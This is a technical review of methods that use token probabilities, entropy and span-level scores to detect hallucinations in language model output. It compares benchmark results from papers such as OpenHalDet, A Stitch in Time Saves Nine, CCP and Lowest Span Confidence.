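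Drawing 15 extra samples and comparing their meanings raised F1 on all six benchmarks, but only by 0.01 to 0.07. Token probabilities came much closer to the sampling methods here than on GPT-3's biographies. This may be partly because short answers have fewer irrelevant tokens to dilute the mean or set the minimum.

### Benchmarks that test only the average

The appendix of *HD-NDEs* defines all four scores but reports results only for mean surprisal and mean entropy, so it doesn't show whether the average or the extreme works better. The results do show that the average can perform badly when the model did not generate the text being scored.

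For one half of the experiment, GPT-4o rewrote true statements about companies, scientific facts, cities and inventions so that they became false with as few changed words as possible. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for instance. The other half took right and wrong answers from four question-answering datasets and chose, for each question, the pair that differed most in wording. Six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters then read these texts. Averaged over the six, the AUROC was:

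| Texts | Mean surprisal | Mean entropy | Keywords only (Focus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 58.1% | 54.7% | 54.1% |
| Scientific facts | 58.1% | 52.7% | 58.8% |
| Cities | 55.1% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Inventions | 52.3% | 46.7% | 59.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 51.4% | 52.0% | 79.7% |
| TriviaQA | 46.5% | 43.6% | 80.2% |
| HaluEval | 43.9% | 48.9% | 73.4% |
| NQ | 55.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

The poor results on the rewritten statements are more likely to come from differences between the statements than from dilution. Dilution can't be the main reason, because the statements are short enough for one very improbable word to change the average a lot. But AUROC compares a false statement about one company with true statements about all the others, and an unusual company name can raise the surprisal more than the false word does. The same names might well affect the maximum too.

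On TriviaQA and HaluEval, mean surprisal scored below 50% with all six models, meaning that wrong answers tended to have lower average surprisal than right ones. The way the pairs were selected may have caused this, because answers that differ a lot in wording often differ in length too. If the wrong answer is longer, its extra predictable words lower its average. The keyword method Focus, which the tables call EUBHD, largely avoided this problem on the four question-answering datasets but gained very little on the rewritten statements.

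The average does much better when models score their own answers. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, had each model answer questions from 17 datasets and compared 16 detectors on the same answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or a refusal to answer, and the researchers dropped the refusals. Perplexity, which ranks answers as mean surprisal does, had these AUROCs:

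| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, eight datasets | 75.99% | 71.24% | 66.64% | 67.20% |
| Answers from supplied documents | 70.76% | 62.07% | 68.97% | – |
| Summaries | 64.35% | 57.91% | – | 54.13% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 78.34% | 66.62% | 63.04% | 77.60% |
| Questions about theorems | 64.48% | 51.30% | 64.79% | 55.33% |
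| Code | 63.78% | 54.35% | – | 67.81% |
| Tool calls | 83.24% | 65.80% | – | 79.90% |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 69.21% | 79.07% | – | 73.73% |

A dash marks five cells where the published figure matches that of another detector based on sampled answers to two decimal places. Two different methods are unlikely to agree that closely five times, so one set of numbers may have been copied over the other.

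The average's results range from near guessing to 83%, depending on both the task and the model. With Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 79.07% on multilingual questions but 51.30% on theorems. The task of answering from supplied documents uses questions from RAGTruth, where the typical error was only about five words long. Dilution should hurt the average most on texts like these, yet it scored 62% to 71%. The average apparently picks up more than the few wrong words, perhaps because a difficult document makes a model less certain throughout and more likely to make mistakes.

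Bouchard and Chauhan found that the mean outperformed the minimum on the arithmetic tasks, GSM8K and SVAMP. OpenHalDet doesn't test this comparison, because none of its 16 detectors uses the minimum token probability or the highest entropy.

On question answering, perplexity beat all four detectors that use only the text, with all four models. Two of these detectors were versions of SelfCheckGPT, and perplexity led the better one by only 0.04 points on the smaller Llama model. Three differences from the 2023 experiment probably helped perplexity: the sampling methods used five extra answers instead of 20, many of the questions called for short answers, and the test left out the strongest method from 2023, the version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts another model. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the models' internal states, beat perplexity on question answering with all four models, scoring between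 74% and 81%.

Qwen3, the newest model family in the benchmark, dates from 2025, so the results may not carry over to the leading models of 2026. Some of those models don't return the token probabilities that such a test needs. For the open models, the missing comparison would be easy to add because the OpenHalDet software already stores the log-probability of every token in every answer. Computing the minimum would not require generating new text.

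## Checking the low-probability tokens of key concepts

The least probable token in a text can be a full stop or an opening "But", so the minimum token probability can be low even when every claim is true. Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, reduce this problem by scoring only a sentence's key concepts, meaning the names, dates, jobs and other phrases central to its factual claims. When a concept scores low, they also look up the claim instead of just flagging it.

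### From a doubtful phrase to a repaired sentence

The method handles one sentence at a time, while the model is still writing the article. The paper's example is an article about Rick Mahler, a baseball pitcher.

1. The model writes a sentence, which states that Mahler was a Major League Baseball pitcher born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida.
2. The software asks the same model for the important phrases in that sentence and gets "Major League Baseball", "pitcher", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida".
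3. It computes a score for each phrase from the token probabilities and keeps the phrases with low scores.
4. Starting with the lowest score, the model turns each phrase into a yes-or-no question, such as whether Mahler was born in Jupiter, Florida.
5. The software runs a web search on the question, and the model answers it from the results.
6. At the first answer that contradicts the sentence, the checking stops and the model rewrites the sentence from the search results. Jupiter, Florida becomes Austin, Texas.
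7. The repaired sentence goes into the prompt, and the model writes the next one.

For the second step, Varshney and colleagues also tried two ready-made tools. Given a sentence about a lawyer who became Deputy Commissioner of the PGA Tour in 1989, an entity extractor found the Tour and the year but missed both jobs. A keyword extractor found the jobs but also returned "eventually" and "worked". Asking the model gave the most sensible lists, though the paper supports this with examples and doesn't measure accuracy.

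The sentences averaged 18.6 words and 3.27 concepts, and the concepts averaged 1.79 words, so the score leaves out roughly two thirds of the text. This removes most of the harmless low probabilities, but also any warning from a wrong verb or a stray "not", since these words are unlikely to be on the list of concepts.

### Three scores for one name

Most concepts have more than one token, so the aggregation problem returns on a smaller scale. For a concept with token probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, Varshney and colleagues compared three scores:

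$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \text{normalized product} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i p_i$$

The normalized product of the token probabilities is their geometric mean. Suppose the model guesses that Duval's teacher was Lemonnier, and the name's three tokens have probabilities 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99. In another sentence, it names a pupil, Vasseur, with higher overall confidence but some uncertainty at every token.

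| Invented name | Token probabilities | Average | Normalized product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonnier | 0.02, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Vasseur | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The near-blind guess looks slightly safer than the other name when scored by the average. The normalized product ranks them correctly, but its value depends on how many pieces the tokeniser splits a name into. If "Lemonnier" had three more pieces, each with a probability of 1, its normalized product would rise to 0.52 while the minimum stayed at 0.02. Varshney and colleagues prefer the minimum for this reason.

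On concepts the researchers labelled by hand, the minimum had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than the maximum or the mean. They plot the curves but don't report the areas, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Ranking sentences by the minimum over concept tokens gave an AUC-PR of 0.623, compared with 0.568 for the minimum over all tokens. Guessing would score about 0.475, since 47.5% of the sentences contained a hallucination. Even the better score therefore covers only 28% of the distance from guessing to a perfect ranking.

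### Which results belong to the probabilities

The experiments, from 2023, are now mostly of historical interest. Varshney and colleagues had GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) write articles on 150 topics, then checked the first five sentences of each against web searches themselves. They counted statements they could neither confirm nor refute as hallucinations. The paper's best-known figures measure different parts of the method, and only some involve token probabilities.

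| Result | What it measures | Role of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-PR of 0.623 | Ranking sentences by the least probable concept token | The only signal |
| About 88% recall | Hallucinated concepts that the web check caught | None, because the software checked every concept |
| 57.6% repaired | Correctly flagged sentences that the rewriting made true | None |
| 47.5% down to 14.5% | Hallucinated sentences before and after the whole method | Choosing which concepts to check |

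Recall on concepts was 88% when a search engine was used to answer the questions, but 46% when the model answered them from memory. The full method skips concepts the model is confident about, which can only lower recall because any false concepts among them go unchecked.

The web check had high recall, but it also wrongly flagged 32% of the correct concepts and 48% of the correct sentences. These false alarms matter less than they would for a detector that only warns the reader, because the rewriting damaged only 3% of the correct sentences it received.

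The detection and repair rates imply a higher error rate than the full method produced. At the sentence level, the web check caught 86% of the hallucinations. If the model repaired 57.6% of those and damaged 3% of the false alarms, about 25% of the sentences would still be wrong, but the full method left only 14.5%. The most likely explanation is that the model builds on false sentences already in the prompt, so repairing one prevents later errors.

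Varshney and colleagues found that sentences were more often false when an earlier one was false. This alone is weak evidence that one error causes another, because a model that has learned little about a topic would make errors in every sentence anyway. The missing ten points are better evidence, although search results left in the prompt might also have helped the later sentences.

The paper doesn't test the full method with every concept checked, or with the same number of concepts chosen at random, so its experiments don't show how much of the fall to 14.5% depended on using the probabilities. The probabilities probably helped mainly by reducing the number of searches.

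Errors also fell in two smaller tests. With Vicuna-13B, an open model, the share of hallucinated sentences fell from 56% to 18%, though the test covered only 50 sentences. On 50 HotpotQA questions that require two facts in sequence, GPT-3.5 got 54% wrong by itself, 38% wrong with search results for the question in the prompt, and 26% wrong with the full method. The drop from 38% to 26% is the fairer measure of what the checking adds to ordinary search, and it amounts to six questions.

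### Failed repairs and the cost of checking

Many failed repairs fixed one error but left another. GPT-3.5 wrote that the motorcycle racer Freddie Frith was born in London in 1929 and began racing in 1951. The rewritten sentence correctly placed his birth in Grimsby in 1909, but it dated the start of his career to 1935, when he won a well-known race, instead of 1930. Stopping at the first contradiction may contribute to this, because the model then rewrites the sentence with evidence about one concept and leaves the others unchecked.

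A repair can also change the subject of a sentence. In an article about Harry S. Kennedy, the model wrote that he was the 35th US president. Based on the search results, it replaced his name with John F. Kennedy's, which made the sentence true but useless in that article.

An average sentence has 3.27 concepts, and checking them all takes about 7.5 extra model calls (one to list them, then two per concept) and 3.27 web searches, plus another call if the sentence needs repair. A five-sentence article would need about 38 calls and 16 searches. Skipping high-probability concepts and stopping early reduce these numbers, and Varshney and colleagues suggest running the checks in parallel or using a smaller model for them. When the interface returns no probabilities, as with several current commercial models, they propose checking every concept or choosing some by a rule of thumb, which loses most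 of the reduction.

### Outlying tokens and a knowledge graph

Niu, Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind RAGTruth, measured the saving directly in a follow-up, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Self-Refinement-Enhanced Knowledge Retrieval*. They answered medical questions with LLaMA-7B and used their method, Re-KGR, to check the answers against a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object (for example, a disease, "diagnosed by" and a test).

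Re-KGR treats a token as doubtful if its value is an outlier relative to the quartiles of the same sentence. The value is either the highest probability at that position or the entropy. In the common version of this rule, an outlier lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the nearer quartile. In the Duval sentence, eight of the ten tokens have a probability of 0.9, so both quartiles are 0.9, the interquartile range is zero, and "Lyon" and the year are both outliers. If all ten tokens had a probability of 0.3, there would be no outliers. Because the rule adapts to the text, the user doesn't have to set a threshold for each domain, but it misses a sentence that is doubtful throughout.

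The model then lists all the factual triples in its answer. For each one that contains an outlying token, the software searches the graph for similar triples. If the best match is close enough, the software keeps the original statement; otherwise it substitutes the closest triple from the graph. This substitution is risky because it overwrites true statements that are missing from the graph.

GPT-4 graded the truthfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. The second model in the table is DoLa, a version of LLaMA-7B that picks tokens by contrasting the predictions of its last layer with those of earlier layers.

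| Answers from | No check | Every triple checked | Only triples with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.527 | 0.518 | 0.537 |
| DoLa | 0.591 | 0.600 | 0.610 |

Selecting triples by their tokens cut the average retrieval time per question from 65 to 16 seconds for LLaMA-7B and from 71 to 26 seconds for DoLa. It also gave slightly better answers than checking every triple, and for LLaMA-7B, checking every triple was worse than checking none. Niu, Li and colleagues suspect that needless checks cause wrong revisions. For example, the model can extract a garbled triple, and the software then changes a correct sentence to match it. The scores differ by only one or two hundredths and a language model was the only judge, so the time saved is the more convincing result. The choice of token value made little difference. With DoLa, selecting by entropy scored 0.610 and selecting by the highest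 probability scored 0.603.

### Removing doubt about wording

Even within a key concept, a low probability may reflect nothing more than a choice of words, as with the three spellings of Tchaikovsky's name. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, separate three kinds of uncertainty at each word:

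- which kind of claim comes next, such as a person's field of study or year of graduation;
- which of several equivalent wordings to use;
- which value the claim has, such as one year or another.

Only uncertainty about the value bears on truth. Their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), removes the other two. For each word $x_j$, the software takes the $K$ most probable alternatives, usually ten, and swaps each one into the text. A natural language inference model then judges whether each new version implies the original, contradicts it or is neutral. Alternatives that imply the original form the set $E_j$ (the same meaning), and those that contradict it form $C_j$ (a rival value for the same claim). Neutral alternatives concern some other claim, and the score ignores them:

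$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{x \in E_j} P(x \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{x \in E_j \cup C_j} P(x \mid x_{<j})}$$

The written word is itself one of the alternatives and belongs to $E_j$. Function words such as "the" and "in" get a CCP of 1. The uncertainty of a whole claim $A$ is one minus the product over its words:

$$U(A) = 1 - \prod_{j \in A} \mathrm{CCP}(x_j)$$

Suppose the model writes that Duval's brother became a doctor. For the last word, it gave a probability of 0.30 to "doctor", 0.20 to "physician", 0.05 to "lawyer", 0.25 to "father" and 0.20 to "citizen". "Physician" means the same as "doctor", and a doctor can also be a father or a citizen. Only "lawyer" conflicts with the claim, so the CCP is $0.50/0.55 = 0.91$, even though the probability of "doctor" is only 0.30.

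For the guessed birth year, every alternative contradicts the original. With ten candidate years at 0.04 each, the CCP is $0.04/0.40 = 0.10$, and with five it is 0.20, but the true value over all 25 years is 0.04. A short list therefore understates the uncertainty. If the written word is the most probable one, the CCP can't fall below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of candidates.

To test the score, Fadeeva and colleagues had several models write biographies of 100 famous people. Another language model split the texts into single claims, and FactScore, an automatic tool, checked each claim against Wikipedia. These are the AUROCs for the English biographies:

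| Claim-level score | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 66% | 66% | 71% | 58% |
| Product of word probabilities | 59% | 60% | 64% | 54% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 58% | 61% | 53% |
| Highest token entropy | 60% | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Asking the model if the claim is true | 53% | 61% | 55% | 53% |

CCP led with every model, by four to seven points. It also had the highest AUC-PR with the three open models, but with GPT-3.5-turbo, asking the model about its own claims scored higher (0.17 against 0.14). OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives, which may partly explain CCP's weaker result with that model. CCP also came first in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, though by only one point in two of the four tests.

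In the table, perplexity, the product and the highest entropy score within three points of each other, although they combine a claim's tokens differently. Changing which alternatives count as uncertainty improves results more than changing the aggregation does. Fadeeva and colleagues also found that the aggregation made little difference to CCP. The minimum, the average and the normalized product all did slightly worse than the plain product.

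That seems to contradict Varshney and colleagues, who found the minimum best, but they never tested the plain product. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole name. A name whose three tokens each have a probability of 0.4 has a probability of 0.064, so it is less likely than a name with tokens at 0.2, 1 and 1, which has a probability of 0.2. The minimum ranks them the other way round. For claims a few words long, the product avoids this mistake, and length doesn't distort it much.

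FactScore's labels agreed with human ones only 77% of the time, so Fadeeva and colleagues also used human labels for Vicuna's claims. Against these labels, CCP reached 78%, compared with 69% for the highest entropy and 72% for FactScore. They conclude that such scores can rival a tool with access to Wikipedia. However, the human-labelled set had only 100 English claims, so the six-point gap between CCP and FactScore could easily be chance.

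Running the inference model added only 8% to the time for writing and scoring, or 3% with a much smaller inference model that worked about as well. These figures exclude splitting the text into claims. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) attributes the advantage of claim-level scores to this splitting, because a whole answer is often too broad to judge for correctness and a single token too small to carry a meaning.

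### When one token triggers a search

When a key concept contains low-probability tokens, Varshney and colleagues search for evidence to check the sentence the model has already written. Low probability can also trigger document retrieval before the model finalizes a sentence. The best-known system that does this is FLARE, introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023).

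FLARE has the model draft the next sentence and keeps the draft if every token has a probability above a threshold $\theta$. Otherwise, it uses the draft as a search query, and the model writes the sentence again with the retrieved documents in its prompt. The decision to search therefore depends on the minimum token probability in the sentence. Before searching, FLARE can remove the least probable words from the query, since a wrong guess would steer the search towards the wrong documents.

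On two-step questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, 28.2% of the answers matched the reference exactly without any search, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. The improvement was smaller on open-ended tasks. Searching at every sentence did not improve results further on the two-step questions, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell once the model searched for more than half of its sentences. The best settings usually searched for 40% to 80% of the sentences, so the trigger is not very selective. The developers warn users of their code that the repeated calls make FLARE expensive.

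Later work still searches during generation, but much of it no longer relies on the uncertainty of a single token. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) argues that a threshold on one token triggers the search too late, when uncertainty has already been building up. Its method, ETC, tracks how entropy changes from token to token and smooths out isolated extremes. If entropy rises from 0.3 to 0.9 to 2.0, ETC could trigger a search before entropy reaches a fixed threshold of 2.5. The smoothing would also weaken the signal from a single uncertain token, such as a guessed year.

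Two methods from January 2026 return to averaging. *L-RAG* (2026) averages the entropy over the first few tokens of the answer, on the grounds that single tokens fluctuate too much. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) has the model draft a whole answer and searches only if the answer's mean surprisal is above a threshold. On HotpotQA and another question set, the accuracy of the answers accepted without a search fell steadily as the threshold rose, so the score separates easy questions from hard ones. An average suits this decision because the system has to judge the question as a whole and the answers are short.

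Thresholds remain a problem in all these systems. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the search cannot start until the model has produced something uncertain, and that entropy triggers need careful calibration for each domain. FLARE also sets no limit on the number of searches, so it is impossible to know in advance how many an answer will need. *AB-RAG* (2026) addresses this with an explicit budget. *Evolve* (2026) drops the trigger and gathers its material before the model starts to write.

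Better timing of retrieval wouldn't help with errors the model makes confidently. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) argues that all signals from inside the model, including FLARE's probabilities and ETC's entropy, may fail to indicate whether a statement is correct. It measures uncertainty from the model's training text instead.

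## Scores built from short spans and from the few worst tokens

Checking key concepts takes extra model calls to identify the concepts. A detector can instead use only the token probabilities and score a short span or the few worst tokens. This is a compromise between averaging every token, which dilutes a local error, and keeping only the worst token, which may be a harmless word such as "But".

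### One formula with the mean and the maximum at its ends

The power mean raises each surprisal to an exponent $r$, averages the results and takes the $r$-th root:

$$M_r = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

With an exponent of 1, the power mean is the ordinary mean surprisal. As the exponent grows, the largest surprisal makes up more of the sum, and the power mean approaches the maximum surprisal. The table gives the power mean for the Duval sentence, where the guessed year has a surprisal of 3.22. The last column gives it for a passage containing the same year and 199 other tokens, each with a probability of 0.9.

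| Exponent | Duval sentence, 10 tokens | Passage of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 0.457 | 0.121 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.251 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 0.856 |
| 20 | 2.87 | 2.47 |
| Limit (maximum) | 3.22 | 3.22 |

The sum contains the largest term at least once and can't exceed $T$ copies of it, so

$$T^{-1/r}\, s_{\max} \;\le\; M_r \;\le\; s_{\max}$$

When one token dominates the sum, the power mean is close to its lower limit. Increasing the length from ten tokens to 200 then divides the year's contribution to the plain average by 20, but divides the exponent-4 score by only $20^{1/4}$, about 2.1.

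The exponent also determines how many mild surprises count as much as one large one. The earlier biography has ten unusual but correct surnames, each with a surprisal of 2.1. With an exponent of 4, the surnames together still add more to the sum than the guessed year does. The year adds more only when the exponent is above about 5.4.

*BMX* (2022), a method for improving automatic measures of text quality, applies the same formula to scores of each token's importance. It tries exponents from −30 to 30 in steps of 0.1. A detector based on surprisal would need a similar search on labelled texts, because the formula gives no reason to choose an exponent of 4 over 6.

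The power mean can also be applied to probabilities, but then lowering the exponent gives the least likely token more weight. For the Duval sentence, an exponent of 1 gives the arithmetic mean of 0.784, the limit at 0 gives the geometric mean of 0.633, and −1 gives the harmonic mean of 0.281. As the exponent goes to minus infinity, the value approaches the minimum of 0.04.

### Averaging the few worst tokens

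Another compromise is to sort the tokens by surprisal and average the $k$ highest. This gives the maximum when $k=1$ and the mean when $k=T$. In the Duval sentence, the average is 1.86 for the two highest tokens and 1.28 for the three highest.

Averaging the surprisal of the two worst tokens can reveal an error that the maximum misses. In the earlier example, the maximum is 5.48, from a harmless "But", with or without the guessed year at 3.22. If all the other tokens are confident, at 0.105, the average of the worst two is 4.35 with the guess and 2.79 without it.

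Choosing $k$ is difficult because nobody knows in advance how many harmless tokens will rank above the error. If $k$ is fixed, longer texts still get higher scores. In the earlier example, where 1% of correct tokens fall below a threshold, a correct 200-token text has a 60% chance of containing at least two of them, compared with 87% for at least one.

Averaging a fixed share of the tokens, such as the worst tenth, reduces this problem but brings back some dilution. In a 200-token passage the worst tenth is 20 tokens, so the guessed year raises their average by 0.156, which is ten times its effect on the full average but a twentieth of its effect on the maximum. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) compares confidence scores for models that read both images and text, including one based on the lowest-scoring percentage of token groups. Some detectors trained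 on labelled examples also average the worst tenth of their token scores.

*Language Model Cascades* (2024) studies systems in which a small model answers first and passes hard questions to a larger one. One of its rules for passing on a question uses a quantile of the token log-probabilities, where quantile 0 is the minimum. In a 200-token answer, the 5% quantile is roughly the tenth-lowest value. A single guessed year barely changes it, however improbable the year is, so a quantile above zero is better suited to answers with many doubtful tokens.

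### Lowest Span Confidence

None of these rules depends on where the tokens are, so two uncertain tokens give the same score whether they form one name or are 100 words apart. *GUT* (2026), which measures uncertainty in the steps of a model's reasoning, averages token uncertainty over a sliding window because a plain average over the step misses local uncertainty. *Lowest Span Confidence* (LSC), by Yitong Qiao and colleagues, combines a short window with a minimum.

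The first version of the paper worked on the model's tokens. Its abstract describes windows of variable length, though its main experiments used windows of three tokens. The latest version uses whole words:

1. The software joins the tokens back into words. A word is any stretch of text without a space, so a comma or full stop belongs to the word before it.
2. It averages the token probabilities within each word. For word $k$ with tokens $G_k$, this gives $q_k = \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{i\in G_k} p_i$.
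3. It averages each word with the next one.
4. It keeps the pair with the lowest average and takes the negative logarithm:

$$\text{risk} = -\ln \min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}$$

In the Duval sentence, the year and the full stop form one word, "1874.", with a probability of $(0.04 + 0.9)/2 = 0.47$.

| Word | Word probability | Average with the next word |
|---|---|---|
| The, painter, Duval, was, born | 0.9 each | 0.9 |
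| in | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Lyon | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| in | 0.9 | 0.685 |
| 1874. | 0.47 | – |

The lowest pair average is 0.685, for "in 1874.", which gives a risk of 0.38. If the model had been sure of the year, the lowest average would have been 0.75 and the risk 0.29. The blind guess therefore raises the risk by only 0.09, but it raises the maximum surprisal from 0.51 to 3.22.

One isolated improbable word can raise the risk by only a limited amount. If its neighbours have a probability of 0.9, no pair can average below 0.45, so the risk can't exceed 0.80 even if the word was nearly impossible. This limits false alarms from a rare but correct surname, but it also limits the warning from a false year, because the score is calculated the same way for both.

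Two neighbouring guesses produce a much stronger signal. Suppose the model writes "Duval taught Jules Perrin in Lyon" with probabilities of 0.05 for "Jules" and 0.10 for "Perrin". The pair averages 0.075, which gives a risk of 2.59. By minimum token probability, this sentence would look slightly safer than the one with the guessed year.

Requiring the low tokens to be adjacent should also reduce false alarms in long texts. In the example where 1% of tokens are low, a correct 200-token text has about a 2% chance of containing two adjacent low tokens, compared with 60% for two anywhere. Low values tend to cluster in real text, so the chance of an adjacent pair is probably higher than 2%.

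Qiao and colleagues tested this behaviour by lowering word probabilities in real answers, keeping the total reduction in log-probability the same each time. On question answering, the risk rose by 0.49 when they lowered the probability of one isolated word, by 0.42 for two separated words and by 1.65 for two adjacent words.

### Results on short answers

The main test uses 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and answers from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. NQ and TriviaQA ask for facts from memory. In SQuAD the model answers from a passage, and in CoQA from a passage and the conversation so far. These are the AUROCs for LSC when a sentence-comparison model decided which answers were correct:

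| Model | NQ | TriviaQA | SQuAD | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 74.63% | 82.63% | 83.99% | 83.46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.27% | 82.21% | 67.28% | 72.95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.26% | 83.56% | 80.00% | 73.98% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.40% | 89.44% | 80.42% | 77.22% |

The mean surprisal did far worse with Llama 2 on the two datasets that supply a passage, SQuAD (38.79%) and CoQA (32.28%), where it ranked wrong answers as safer than right ones more often than not. The minimum token probability reached 75.16% on SQuAD and 73.12% on CoQA.

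Qiao and colleagues attribute the weakness of the mean to dilution, but dilution alone would only push a score towards 50%. Since 32% is well below that, something else must also be reversing the ranking, plausibly the way the researchers labelled answers.

The paper used two rules for marking an answer correct. The first requires a similarity of at least 0.9 to a reference answer, as scored by the sentence-comparison model. The second requires a word overlap with the reference (measured by ROUGE-L) of at least 0.5. One example in the first version of the paper is a question about which industry was centred in Bedfordshire. The reference is "lace", and the model answered "The British lace industry." The overlap is 0.4, so the second rule would count this reasonable answer as wrong.

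If wordy answers often fail these rules, the mean would rate them as less uncertain than correct answers, because the extra words are easy to predict and lower the average uncertainty. The same labels would make the minimum token probability look better at detecting errors than it is, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an improbable token.

The paper's figures fit this explanation, although its experiments don't test it. Qiao and colleagues measured how strongly each score rises with the number of words in correct answers. The rank correlation was −0.08 for the mean, 0.22 for the minimum token, 0.28 for LSC and 0.43 for the least probable whole word. With similarity labels, the question-answering AUROCs of these four scores follow the same order. With word-overlap labels, LSC and the least probable word are almost tied:

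| Score | QA, similarity labels | QA, word-overlap labels | RAGTruth | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 62.06% | 63.85% | 47.32% | 57.27% |
| Minimum token probability | 75.17% | 74.78% | 42.82% | 49.00% |
| Two neighbouring tokens | 77.53% | 77.15% | 56.78% | 54.81% |
| Least probable word | 80.70% | 78.61% | 37.49% | 56.54% |
| Two least probable words, anywhere | 82.03% | 80.42% | 43.68% | 58.42% |
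| LSC (two neighbouring words) | 79.86% | 78.67% | 58.74% | 59.55% |
| Five neighbouring words | 74.84% | 74.92% | 61.62% | 61.51% |

(The two question-answering figures for the mean follow from the gaps that the paper reports between it and LSC.)

On question answering, scoring whole words instead of tokens helps more than pairing does. The least probable word alone roughly matches LSC, and averaging the two least probable words, wherever they occur, beats LSC by about two points.

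Qiao and colleagues tested the differences between the scores for significance in 32 settings (four models, four datasets and two labelling rules). They resampled the answers 1,000 times and applied a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. LSC differed significantly from mean surprisal in 26 settings and from the minimum token in 19. It beat the least probable word in only 12 settings, and three of those leads were significant.

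LSC thresholds carried over fairly well from one dataset to another. The researchers chose a threshold on one question-answering dataset, applied it unchanged to the other three, and measured balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

| Score | Balanced accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|
| Least probable word | 69.55% |
| LSC | 69.31% |
| Semantic entropy | 64.47% |
| Minimum token probability | 64.32% |

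Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. For 100 questions, generating one answer each took 11.2 seconds, while generating seven each and comparing their meanings took 55.8 seconds, including the time to load the comparison model.

A single threshold still treats short and long answers differently. With a threshold that catches 80% of wrong answers, LSC wrongly flagged 30% of correct answers in the shortest quarter and 71% in the longest. Scoring by the least probable word wrongly flagged 25% and 77%.

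Qiao and colleagues designed LSC and ran all of these tests themselves. They describe it as competitive with methods that sample several answers or use a model's internal states, over seven benchmarks that include HotpotQA. Their results on smaller tests were less favourable. The minimum-token score was slightly ahead of LSC on PopQA (81.97% to 81.42%) and almost ten points ahead on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions (61.51% to 51.80%), though only one model family had complete labels for SimpleQA. The ceiling on isolated words could easily explain such a gap when a model puts a single guessed date in a sentence, but not when it gives a one-word answer, which has no neighbour to average with.

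### Results on longer texts

Qiao and colleagues scored 899 RAGTruth responses using the probabilities from the Llama 2 model (7B or 13B) that wrote each one. People had marked errors in 411 of the responses.

| AUROC on RAGTruth | Questions | Summaries | Business descriptions | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 48.43% | 48.45% | 25.83% | 47.32% |
| Minimum token probability | 41.03% | 50.72% | 38.76% | 42.82% |
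| Two neighbouring tokens | 59.29% | 50.59% | 43.95% | 56.78% |
| LSC | 62.41% | 50.26% | 48.73% | 58.74% |
| Sentence with the lowest average | 53.70% | 53.95% | 60.42% | 67.06% |

Both the mean and the minimum are below chance on the whole set. LSC is above chance at 58.74%, mainly because of the questions, and does no better than guessing on summaries and business descriptions. The sentence average, which takes the lowest mean word probability of any sentence, is the best score overall and on two of the three tasks.

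The pooled column also mixes detection with differences between the tasks. LSC ranks business descriptions at chance but has an AUC-PR of about 83% on them, which suggests that most of them contain an error. A score can therefore do better in the pooled column just by rating business descriptions as riskier than answers to questions.

When Qiao and colleagues compared only responses of similar length from the same task and model, LSC ranked the flawed response as riskier in 52.3% of 8,142 pairs. A score based on the two least probable words anywhere in the response did so in 43.4%. Requiring the words to be adjacent clearly helps, but 52.3% is barely above the 50% expected by chance.

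The mean may be so badly reversed on business descriptions because faithful ones have to carry over specific details, such as opening hours, that the model could have phrased or ordered in many ways. An unsupported remark about friendly staff may be easier to predict. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

Widening the window from two words to five improved the result on RAGTruth from 58.74% to 61.62%. This fits the typical length of the marked errors, about five words, though longer windows also smooth out more words that are surprising but harmless. On question answering, each widening beyond two words lowered the AUROC.

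The lowest value was a poor guide to where the error was. In responses with a marked error, the least probable token fell inside a marked passage only 1% of the time, and the pair LSC selected overlapped a marked passage 14% of the time. Hallucinated words make up roughly 13% of a flawed RAGTruth response, so picking a pair at random might do about as well as LSC.

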